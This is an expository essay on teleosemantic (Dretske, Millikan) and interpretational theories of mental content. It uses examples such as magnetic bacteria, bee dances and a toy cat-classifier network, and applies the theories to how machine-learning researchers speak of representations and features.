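# Teleosemantic and interpretational theories of mental representation, and what they imply for artificial neural networks

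## What it means for an internal state to represent something

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that is about something, such as a belief about the weather, a memory of Paris or a fear of the dentist. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Most physical things lack it. An iceberg, unlike a belief about icebergs, is not about anything, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out. But a brain is a physical thing too, so something has to explain how its states come to be about the world. Teleosemantic theories try to explain this by what evolution or learning selected those states to do. Interpretational theories try to explain it by how useful it is to describe a system in terms of meaning. Philosophers developed both kinds of theory with humans and animals in mind, but the theories now bear on artificial neural networks too, because researchers routinely report that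 a trained network represents a colour, a language or the truth of a sentence.

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it presents as true. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. The machine goes into one physical state, then another, and these cause a third. It adds if some mapping pairs its states with numbers so that the third state's number is always the sum of the first two. The physical states are the vehicles, which do all the causing, and the numbers are the contents.

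A state's content also determines its accuracy conditions, the circumstances in which the state would be correct. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days. If the same pattern of neurons instead represented that today is hot, it would be true on hot days, even if the neurons were unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. The content question is what gives it its particular content. Two biologists might agree that a pattern in a frog's brain represents something but disagree about whether it represents flies or food. Most of the philosophical debate has been about the content question, but for neural networks the status question is just as open.

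### Getting things wrong

A state misrepresents when it occurs with its usual content and that content is false. Most philosophers in this field treat misrepresentation as one of the central issues. If Colleen's spots mean measles, then Colleen has measles; if she turns out to have an allergy instead, the spots never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles", however, keeps its meaning even when she is perfectly healthy. Like the spots, smoke and tree rings carry information and can be misread, but they cannot themselves be false. A belief, like the sentence, can be false and still keep its content. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of teleosemantics, wrote in 1988 of "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong", and held that only a system with this power has anything like meaning when it gets things right.

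This requirement rules out the simplest theory of content, the crude causal theory, on which a representation R means that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every instance of R. Suppose that Joan glimpses a small fox at dusk and thinks that there is a cat in the garden.

1. Cats usually cause Joan's thoughts of this type, so the obvious candidate for their content is *a cat is present*.
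2. This time a small fox caused one.
3. On the crude causal theory, thoughts of this type can mean *a cat is present* only if cats cause every one of them. A fox caused this one, so that content is out.
4. What does cause every one of them is a cat or a small fox. The content must therefore be *a cat or a small fox is present*.
5. A small fox is present. Joan's thought is true.

So Joan has made no mistake, and nobody else ever will either, because each wrong cause counts as one of the things the thought is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this trouble famous as the disjunction problem, named for the "or"s that join the causes in every content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds LSD, brain tumours and well-placed electrodes to the things that might cause a thought about an animal.

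The problem also arises without error. If someone asks what kind of animal is called Fido, the question may cause a thought of a dog. No one has a false belief here, but the thought is about dogs rather than the question, and a causal theory must explain why. It must also explain why a thought caused by seeing a cat in the garden is about the cat rather than the reflected light, the retinal image or the neural activity in between, which also cause the thought. Philosophers call content about the external object, here the cat, distal content.

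An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, and Dennis Stampe tried something like this in 1977. At noon and at close range, Joan does not mistake foxes for cats. This helps exclude foxes, but her retinal image is also among the causes in good conditions, so the repair does not settle which cause in the chain her thought represents. Nor does it explain why the content is *cat* rather than *cat in good light*, which fits the remaining causes equally well. Defining good conditions as those in which Joan's thoughts are correct would be circular, because a thought must already have a content to be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no general agreement that any approach picks out the right causes without presupposing meaning.

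A percent sign has derived meaning, since it means what it does only because people agree to use it that way. A state has original meaning if it means something without anyone having given it that meaning, as thoughts appear to do.

Teleosemantics gets its standard of correctness from functions. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and in the same way a state might have a function that it fails to perform, for example in poor light. For Dretske, the content of a state is what it has the function of indicating. Interpretational theories make having content depend at least partly on whether describing the system in terms of content succeeds. That label covers two different views. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a whole system, such as a person or a chess computer, has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. In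 *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan considers the states inside a system and regards their content as an informal gloss on a computation that theorists can describe without it. The title of Mace and Roskies's *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* sums up Egan's position that the vehicles, meaning the states that carry content, are real and that their contents serve the theorist's purposes. Dennett's test doesn't require examining vehicles, so an objection to one view may not apply to the other.

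### A toy network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A very small one that sorts pictures of animals into cats and everything else is enough to show the parts that matter here. For each picture, it receives two numbers from 0 to 1, one for how pointed the ears look and one for how short the muzzle looks. Two units sit between the input and the output. Unit 1 triples the ear number and subtracts the muzzle number. Unit 2 triples the muzzle number and subtracts the ear number. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two units' results minus 3.5, and a positive output counts as "cat".

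| Picture | Ears | Muzzle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| German shepherd | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Bloodhound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Fox, seen head-on | 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The numbers under the two units are activations, which change with every picture, and the multipliers are weights, which stay fixed after training.

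The weights of a real network start out more or less random, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them. Say that partway through training the output multiplies each unit by 0.8 instead of 1. The cat picture then gives 0.8 × 4 − 3.5 = −0.3, which is the wrong answer. If the target is 0.5, the squared error is 0.64. Calculus gives the rate at which that error changes as each weight changes. Here the rate is −3.2 for both output weights, so raising them lowers the error. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, both output weights go from 0.8 to 0.96, and the cat picture now gives 0.34. Training a large model consists of an enormous number of these steps, each applied to all the weights together.

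We can plot the two activations as a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. The cat is at (2, 2), the shepherd at (3, 0), the pug at (0, 3) and the bloodhound at (0, 0). No cut-off on unit 1 alone separates the cat from the dogs, because the cat's 2 falls between the pug's 0 and the shepherd's 3. Unit 2 has the same problem, since the cat's 2 falls between the shepherd's 0 and the pug's 3. The sum of the two activations does separate them. It measures how far a point lies along the diagonal, which is a direction in activation space.

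Large models have thousands of axes, and single units in them often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to straight-line directions as a useful approximation, though it has known counterexamples.

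A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can predict some property from them. A probe for pointed ears would work here, because unit 1 is at least 2 for the cat and the shepherd and zero for the pug and the bloodhound. But if every cat in the collection were posed on a sofa and every dog on grass, a probe for sofas would score perfectly on the same activations, even though the network's only information about furniture came from ears and muzzles.

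An intervention changes the activations directly to test their effect on the output. Adding 2 to each unit while the network processes the bloodhound raises the output from −3.5 to 0.5, so the network now classifies the bloodhound as a cat. This shows that position along the diagonal affects the network's answer, which a successful probe alone would not show.

The fox's muzzle looks short when seen head-on, and the network classifies the fox as a cat. The network's internal state was false if the diagonal represents cats, but accurate if it represents pointed ears with a short muzzle, in which case only the final label was wrong. The probe and the intervention give the same results on either reading, so the disjunction problem arises for the network as it did in the case of Joan's fox. The labels on the training pictures might settle the question, since whoever wrote them meant cats, but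 the labels in this collection fit both readings equally well. A large language model does most of its early learning by predicting the next piece of raw text, which has no such labels.

### "Representation" and "feature" in machine learning

In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest version of this usage, in which anything that varies with the data represents the data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This definition is useful for comparing how two networks encode the same images, but it doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. The paper gives the example of someone in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's brain states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's,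 so by this definition nothing has gone wrong.

The loose sense also doesn't determine a single content. Suppose that a region of the brain responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. In purely informational terms, its activity represents *face or outlet*. The response to an outlet can count as a mistake only once someone specifies a task, such as recognising other people.

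It is a mistake to measure representation in the loose sense and draw a conclusion about the strict one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find this mistake in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. Huh and colleagues took many pairs of inputs and checked whether different models treat the same pairs as similar. Larger and better models agreed more, and they proposed that this is because all the models approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept the word "representation" for what was measured, but object that agreement between two sets of activations does not determine what either set is about. Two copies of the toy network would agree perfectly, and that agreement would not help answer the fox question.

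"Feature" is also ambiguous between vehicle and content, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). One of the working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) makes a feature a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the word's meanings, all of them parts of the model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and makes a causal difference to its expression.

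Williams and colleagues want to keep the two senses apart because one belongs to research on what models represent and the other to research on which parts of a model do the representing. For example, the bloodhound experiment is good evidence that the toy network has a cat feature, if that means that some direction inside the network drives the answer "cat". But it is no evidence that this direction is about cats rather than any short-faced animal with pointed ears.

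## Dretske: content as what a state has the function of indicating

Fred Dretske developed his theory of content over most of a decade. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defined what it takes for one thing to carry information about another. The essay "Misrepresentation" (1986) used functions to explain how a state can be wrong about the world. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argued that content of this kind helps explain what people and animals do.

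### Indication

A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left if and only if, given the reading, the probability that there is petrol left is 1. The example comes from Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Dretske later called this relation indication. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a signal R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if:

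1. C does obtain, and
2. the probability that C obtains, given R, is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

Dretske called these background conditions channel conditions. For the gauge, they would include sound wiring and a float that moves freely.

Requiring a probability of 1 is demanding, but Dretske had reasons for it. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal that made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy would then carry both pieces of information. But if colour and weight are independent, the probability that the ball is both red and heavy is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is both. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals, even if each link met the threshold. If a sound makes it 0.91 probable that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing makes it 0.91 probable that someone is pressing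 the button, the sound may make it only 0.83 probable that someone is pressing the button. Dretske also thought that a lower threshold would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

Coincidence is not enough for indication either. A thermometer doesn't indicate the temperature of the room next door, even if the two rooms happen to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if the room next door were freezing. But a signal can indicate a condition that doesn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out that the two might have a common cause, as when a drop in air pressure both moves a barometer and brings rain.

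The standard objection to this definition is that hardly anything in the real world has a probability of 1. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the wires. Dretske replied that a refrigerator can be empty even though it contains air molecules, because molecules don't count when someone is looking for food. In the same way, a weakened spring doesn't count as a possibility when we ask what a working voltmeter indicates. He admitted that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we treat as fixed, but argued that our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element.

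That may be a good defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is weaker for a theory of content. If channel conditions are whatever somebody finds it reasonable to ignore, then what a state indicates depends partly on that person, but Dretske wanted information to exist whether or not anyone interprets it. *Explaining Behavior* uses a less arbitrary standard for animals, which requires an internal state to be reliable only in the animal's natural habitat.

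Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, objected that habitats have no sharp boundaries. In an example he took from Dretske, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and so also avoid viceroys, which are assumed to taste fine but look like monarchs. The state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where viceroys are common. If viceroys gradually become more common across a bird species' range, Stich could see no principled way to say where the state stops indicating monarchs. Dretske could accept this, since a content that is vague in the middle of the range can still be clear at both ends. But he would then have to accept that, for a bird in the middle, there may be no fact about whether avoiding a viceroy is a mistake.

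### Functions and mistakes

The first clause of the definition means that a state cannot falsely indicate something, just as Colleen's spots cannot falsely indicate measles. If a fuel gauge sticks at half full and the tank then runs dry, the reading doesn't indicate petrol. Indication is also less specific than belief. Any signal that indicates that a shape is a square also indicates that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle, whereas the belief that it is a square has only that content.

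The stuck gauge still has the function of indicating how much petrol there is, because its makers installed it to do that. This is why we can call its reading wrong. Dretske proposes that R represents C if and only if R has the function of indicating C. R misrepresents when it has that function and occurs when C does not obtain.

The gauge got its function from engineers, who already have thoughts. A theory meant to explain thought needs functions that don't depend on anybody's intentions, and philosophers usually turn to the etiological theory of functions for these. It defines an item's function as whatever past items of its kind did that explains why selection favoured them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so the function of a heart is to pump. The philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which covers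 physiology, adds that this contribution to the ancestors' fitness must have caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because functions depend on the past. If functions were present abilities, the stopped heart would have lost that function and so could not be malfunctioning. Functions can also lapse over time. An emu's ancestors flew, but its wings no longer have the function of flight, so some versions of the historical theory count only recent selection.

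Dretske seems to have had an etiological theory of function in mind, although Stich complained that *Explaining Behavior* never analyses the notion and leaves readers to rely on their intuitions. He thought that functions could come from learning as well as from evolution. In his early example, a teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's answers, until something in the child's head responds consistently to birds. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird.

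Learning also helps with the problem that a state indicates more than it represents. Everything that indicates water also indicates oxygen atoms, yet a child who learns to recognise water doesn't acquire the concept of oxygen atoms instead. Dretske proposed testing the child on rust, which also contains oxygen atoms. The child won't respond to rust, because the properties that produce the response are the ones that carry information about water. This test works because oxygen atoms can occur without water. It helps less when two conditions always occur together as far as the learner can tell.

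### The magnetic bacteria

Some ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen and live in the sediment at the bottom. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that the field lines are inclined, so a bacterium that swims along them reaches the mud. In the northern hemisphere, that means swimming towards magnetic north. But the bacteria follow any magnet, and the Exploratorium's *Magnetic Bacteria* describes how they change direction when someone turns a magnet near them. A bar magnet in the right place can therefore lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die.

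Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and a bacterium misdirected by a bar magnet looks like an example. It is a mistake if the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate where there is little oxygen, or to indicate the direction of the Earth's magnetic north. But their function might be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium. In that case they are working perfectly, because the bar magnet has changed the direction of that field.

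These descriptions fit the history of selection equally well. Ancestral magnetosomes helped bacteria survive by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field and thereby the location of oxygen-free mud, so they were selected for indicating both. Dretske concluded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

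Few people would mind if bacteria turned out not to represent anything, but the same argument applies to vision. The visual system detects a cat in the garden through the reflected light and the image on the retina, so selection for indicating cats was also selection for indicating the light and the image. Functions alone therefore don't explain why the visual system represents the cat rather than the light or the image. This is the problem of distal content, which causal theories already faced. It differs from the question of what a state represents an object as. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* explains the difference with cells in a toad's brain that worms activate. Philosophers disagree about whether the cells represent a worm, a snack or a small, long, moving object, but these all describe the thing in front of the toad. The problem of distal content is to explain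 why the cells represent that thing at all, rather than the toad's retina.

### Learning new routes

Dretske's answer begins with an animal that can detect the same thing in more than one way. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce an internal state R.

1. R isn't about the visual pattern on the retina, because the sound produces R just as well.
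2. R isn't about the sound, because the visual pattern produces R just as well.
3. The snake is behind both, so R seems to be about the snake.
4. But R might instead be about *this visual pattern or that sound*.

A third sense would only lengthen the list in step 4, so Dretske appealed to learning. Suppose the rat can also learn that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, so that the smell comes to produce R, and can keep learning other signs in the same way. The list of nearer stimuli that produce R can then change throughout the rat's life. Dretske argued that if R has the same content all along, that content must be the snake.

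Barry Loewer questioned this solution in 1987, and so did Dennett. One problem is that the list of stimuli a rat could ever learn to use may be enormous but finite, because the rat has a limited number of receptors and each can be in only so many distinguishable states. Another is that Dretske seems to assume, without argument, that R keeps the same content. R could instead mean *this sight or that sound* on Monday and *this sight, that sound or this smell* on Friday.

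Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to talk about content that stays the same over time, and offers a better reply. Contents should match functions, and the mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli learning happens to recruit. No mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to a particular finite list of stimuli, so the reply deals with both the Monday list and the Friday list. It doesn't obviously make the snake the content, though, because "whatever stimuli learning happens to recruit" still describes stimuli. The reply also needs to explain why the rat's learning recruits those stimuli and not others. The smell comes to produce R because it goes with snakes, and the ability to learn such things helped the rat's ancestors because snakes are dangerous. On this reading, the snake explains which stimuli are on the list, and that seems a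 better reason for calling it the content than the length of the list.

A more basic limitation is that the answer applies only to states whose triggers an animal can learn to change. Some perceptual systems are innate, and some psychologists believe that certain basic concepts are too. If content required learning, these could never misrepresent anything. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for determinate content, but he then has no explanation of how an innate perceptual state can represent a distant object.

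Peter Schulte proposed an explanation in 2018 that doesn't require learning. As a tennis ball flies away, its image on the retina shrinks, but the ball still looks about the same size because a constancy mechanism keeps the perception steady. This mechanism produces the same state in response to very different retinal images, so none of those images is a good candidate for what the state represents. To rule out the disjunction *this image or that image or that one* as the content, Schulte added a rule that a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes.

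Garson objected that this rule is ad hoc, and that constancy mechanisms are just one example of Dretske's more general idea of many inputs leading to one state. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) rejected these criticisms and argued that the Dretskean alternative is not viable, because it faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. The empirical problem does need an answer, because if a toad can't learn new triggers for its worm-detecting cells, Dretske's solution doesn't work for them, even if it works well for the kangaroo rat. Garson recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's theory, although Neander had a different answer, which favours the distant object because the nearer stimuli carry information about it and not the other way round. Something like Schulte's or Neander's answer looks necessary for innate perception,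 while Dretske's works best for states that an animal can attach to new signs.

### Recruitment and the explanation of behaviour

Dretske also wanted content to help explain behavior. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. Nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and neuroscientists may one day be able to describe every step. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out Dretske's worry that biology would then fully explain what Fred did, leaving nothing for the content of his thoughts to explain.

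His solution relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause starts a process, while a structuring cause is why the trigger has the effect it does. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates this with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Indication can be part of a structuring explanation, as it is for a thermostat. The thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and the bending switches on the furnace. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its curvature indicates the temperature.

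Learning can give a state the function of indicating something, as the engineer did. In Dretske's example, a rat is in a box with a light and a bar, and pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on.

1. From the start, some state C in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but C has no effect on pressing.
2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and gets food.
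3. After enough of these rewards, C begins to cause pressing.
4. It does so because it indicated the light. A state that had nothing to do with the light would not have gained control of the rat's paw in this way.

Dretske calls this recruitment. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents that the light is on. He counts it as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one, since he thinks of beliefs as maps "by means of which we steer". The light and the nerve impulses explain why the rat pressed the bar just now, and what C indicates explains why C leads to pressing at all. This is why Dretske continued to require learning for content that explains behaviour, even after he seems to have stopped requiring it for content in general. In an inherited reflex, the connection between internal state and movement exists because of what happened to the animal's ancestors, not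 because of anything its own states have indicated. Gradient descent, like the rat's learning, gives internal states control over output, which makes it a possible case of recruitment.

Dretske's account faces a difficulty about timing. He holds that C acquires its meaning when the fact that it indicates the light begins to explain something. Before that, C indicated the light but did not represent it. So indication connected C to the bar, and content seems to have arrived too late to explain the connection. Dretske's best reply is that, once training is over, having this content just consists in having been recruited because it indicated the light. Explaining a later press by C's content then means explaining it by that history. The reply also covers mistakes. If a reflection fools the rat, C indicates nothing about the light on that occasion, but the rat still presses because of what C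 indicated during training. On this account, content does explain behaviour, but only through the history of training.

Stich raised a different problem about the same rat. Suppose the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. C then indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. It even indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich agreed that indicating the state of the power grid is not C's function, but he could not see how to choose among several of the other candidates. Recruitment doesn't obviously favour the light. The rat gets fed because the bar is connected to the food, and the light matters only because it comes on at the same time. If the explanation of C's new role is supposed to determine what C represents, *pressing the bar will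 produce food* is at least as good a candidate as *the light is on*.

Lockery and Stich also compared Dretske's account with what neuroscientists knew in 1989. Researchers had found states of the nervous system that vary with particular stimuli, and places in the brain and spinal cord where artificial stimulation produces particular movements. They knew much less about how rewards link such states to movements. Lockery and Stich thought that Dretske had identified a kind of representation that would be useful in animal psychology, but that it was a poor model of human thought. Fred's belief about the beer shows why the account is at least incomplete. He may have put the beer in the fridge an hour ago, and no series of rewards has connected that belief to walking into the kitchen. Dretske could say that Fred learned the concepts of beer and fridge separately and has now combined them. He would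 then need to explain how states that acquired their functions one at a time combine into a new belief that guides behaviour the first time Fred has it.

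## Millikan: content as what the user of a signal needs to be true

Ruth Millikan starts from whatever uses a state and asks what must be true of the world for that use to succeed, whereas Dretske started from what the state indicates. She set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), summarized it in "Biosemantics" (1989), and developed it further in books published in 2004 and 2017.

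Millikan disagrees with Dretske that a mental state's function could be to carry information. A function is an effect that selection favoured, but whether a state carries information depends on how it came about, not on its effects. Metapsychology's review of her 2004 book, *Varieties of Meaning*, describes her alternative, in which sense organs produce states that carry information when they work in their normal way, but producing such states is not their function.

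### Proper functions

Millikan calls a thing's purpose its proper function. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction" (*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, 1995). This etiological theory of function covers more than organs. Words and sentence patterns also have proper functions, because speakers copy them from one another. English speakers keep using declarative sentences because these often enough give hearers true beliefs, and hearers keep believing the sentences because doing so often enough benefits them.

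*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) offers this historical definition as a theoretical one, not as an analysis of what people mean by "function". Millikan's main complaint about definitions that leave out history is that they can't properly handle cases like the stopped heart. A drawback of her own definition is that a creature with no history, such as the philosophers' Swampman, would have no proper functions.

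New things can have functions too. A chameleon might turn a shade that no chameleon has been before. The mechanism in its skin has the function of matching the skin to the background, so this shade has the function of hiding the chameleon here and now. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. She thinks even the belief that persimmons cure mumps can have one, because the mechanisms that form beliefs have functions. This gives her the outline of an answer to the problem that Fred's belief about the beer raised for Dretske, since a belief can have a function without its own history of rewards. To complete the answer, someone would have to say what the mechanisms that form human beliefs do.

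### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

For Millikan, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. They can be separate animals. For example, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover in response are consumers.

The producer and consumer of a signal can also be parts of one animal. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives the example of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have three alarm calls. The leopard call makes them run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each monkey plausibly also has three kinds of brain state, which its visual system produces and its motor system consumes. Papineau, who developed a closely related theory, applies the same account to these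 brain states as to the calls.

A Normal condition is a circumstance that helps explain how a mechanism performed its function on the occasions that led to the mechanism's selection. Millikan capitalises "Normal" because these conditions need not be usual. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, and the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for doing so, but nearly all sperm die without meeting one.

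### Working out a content

Millikan's theory amounts to a procedure for finding what a signal means.

1. Find what the consumer does in response to the signal, and which effect of doing it explains why selection favoured consumers of this kind.
2. Look at the past occasions when the response had that effect, and find the correspondence between signals and the world that explains its success.
3. The content of each signal is whatever that correspondence pairs with it.

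Millikan calls the correspondence between signals and the conditions they represent a mapping rule. Beavers dive when they hear a tail splash, which gets them away from danger. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at about the place and time of the splash, and otherwise only wasted energy. So a splash at a certain place and time means that there is danger at that place and time.

The time and place of a beaver's splash are part of the signal. A splash at the north end of the pond at dusk means danger there at dusk, while an identical splash at the south end at dawn means danger there at dawn. So although beavers use only one kind of splash, their splashes form a system of signals with different contents.

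Under this procedure, what the splash means doesn't depend on what caused it. If a falling branch startled the beaver, the splash still means danger, and it is false. The procedure also lets Millikan answer the problem of distal content without appealing to learning. Diving has helped beavers by getting them away from danger, so the splash is about the danger and not the image on the beaver's retina. In "Biosemantics", she treated Dretske's magnetic bacteria in the same way. Swimming north helps them only if it gets them to oxygen-free water, so the magnetosome represents the direction of that water, and the bar magnet makes it misrepresent that direction.

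### The bee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and then fly off to look for it. The angle of the dance from the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar from the sun. The length of the part in which the bee waggles corresponds to the distance. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, makes up a simpler rule for distance, which is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. Combined with the rule for direction, it gives contents like these:

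| Waggles | Angle from the vertical | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40° | Nectar 100 metres away, 40° from the direction of the sun |
| 2 | 40° | Nectar 150 metres away, 40° from the direction of the sun |
| 2 | 50° | Nectar 150 metres away, 50° from the direction of the sun |
| 6 | 84° | Nectar 50 metres away, 84° from the direction of the sun |

The correct rule for mapping waggles to distances depends on the bees that watch the dance. Shea also invents a rule with no pattern, which pairs two waggles with 300 metres, three with 60 and four with 150. Three waggles would mean 60 metres if ancestral bees had flown 60 metres after seeing three waggles and had found nectar there often enough.

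A rule with a pattern does have the advantage of extending to new cases. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, that dance would have a content, because the bees have a general way of turning angles into directions of flight, and that gives each angle a derived proper function. If the rule were a patternless list that stopped at five waggles, a dance with six would have no content.

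Millikan compares this with our ability to understand new sentences. Shea thinks the comparison is limited, because three waggles already mean that there is nectar 100 metres away, whatever the angle of the dance, whereas the words "is tall" aren't true or false until someone adds a subject. So the bee dance shows how a signal that has never been sent before can have content, but not how concepts combine into a thought.

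Some philosophers also dispute how much the mapping rules explain. Millikan sometimes writes as if the mapping were the basic relation of representing, with functions needed only to explain how representations can be wrong. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that there are far too many mappings. Five dances can be paired with five distances in 120 ways without using any distance twice, and mathematically each pairing is as good a mapping as any other. Shea replies on Millikan's behalf that the history of selection picks out one of them. The bees survived because there was nectar at 100 metres when they saw three waggles and flew 100 metres.

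Shea's reading seems better. If a mapping were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything else. For example, a neural network's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses for words, would represent almost anything.

### Signals that are usually false

Millikan's theory allows a signal to mean something that is rarely present when the signal occurs. Papineau imagines vervets so cautious that most of their eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Suppose that looking up for nothing lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and failing to look up when there is an eagle lowers it by 500. If only one call in a hundred is true, a monkey that responds to all hundred loses 99 units but avoids losing 500. Selection would favour responding, and only because of the true calls, since looking up at a cloud has no benefit. The call therefore means that there is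 an eagle, even though the probability of an eagle, given the call, is 0.01.

On Dretske's definition, such a call would not indicate an eagle. Millikan doesn't need Dretske's channel conditions either. The correspondence only has to have held often enough for the consumers to benefit from it, and how often that is depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Most blinks can be useless as long as some keep something out of the eye. But Millikan thinks nobody could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false.

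Success can also come from a false representation. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that it believes has water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey happens to find a pool on the way. The belief is false even though it led the monkey to water. Its content comes from how such beliefs have Normally helped, and they have Normally helped because the water was where the monkey believed it to be.

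### Describing and directing at once

The signals discussed so far have contents that are true or false, but some representations are for getting things done. Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use a list of groceries as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, but in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

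Beliefs are descriptive. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry only if there is an umbrella there. Desires are directive, in that their function is to help bring about what is desired, even if most of them never succeed.

Millikan argues that the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct behavior. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. One example is the call a hen makes when she finds food, which brings her chicks to it.

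- The call has the function of getting the chicks to come, so it has the directive content *come here now and eat*.
- It Normally helps them only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has the descriptive content *there is food here now*.

Bee dances are also both descriptive and directive, since they represent where the nectar is and where to go.

Millikan thinks the hen's call is more primitive than either a description or an instruction, rather than a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description or a pure goal only by combining it with the other, so an animal that has them separately must be able to draw inferences from the two together. Chicks don't need to do this to respond to the call, because it leads directly to their coming. Millikan expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later. She also suggests that some human thoughts are still pushmi-pullyu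 representations. For example, someone's intention to spend June in Paris guides them to book a ticket, and when they plan the rest of the summer, it also represents where they will be in June.

Ward (2026), however, argues that we should attribute directive states much more sparingly, and that such a state must help to bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. The hen's call may pass this test, because chicks in different places have to take different routes to the food. A signal that always set off the same movement would probably fail it, and calling that signal an instruction seems to add nothing to calling it a trigger.

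### Oxygen and crows

Millikan's procedure finds a signal's content by explaining past successes, and these explanations can include many conditions. The beavers that dived to safety also needed oxygen and gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a perceptual state would then mean, among other things, that the oxygen concentration is above 18 per cent.

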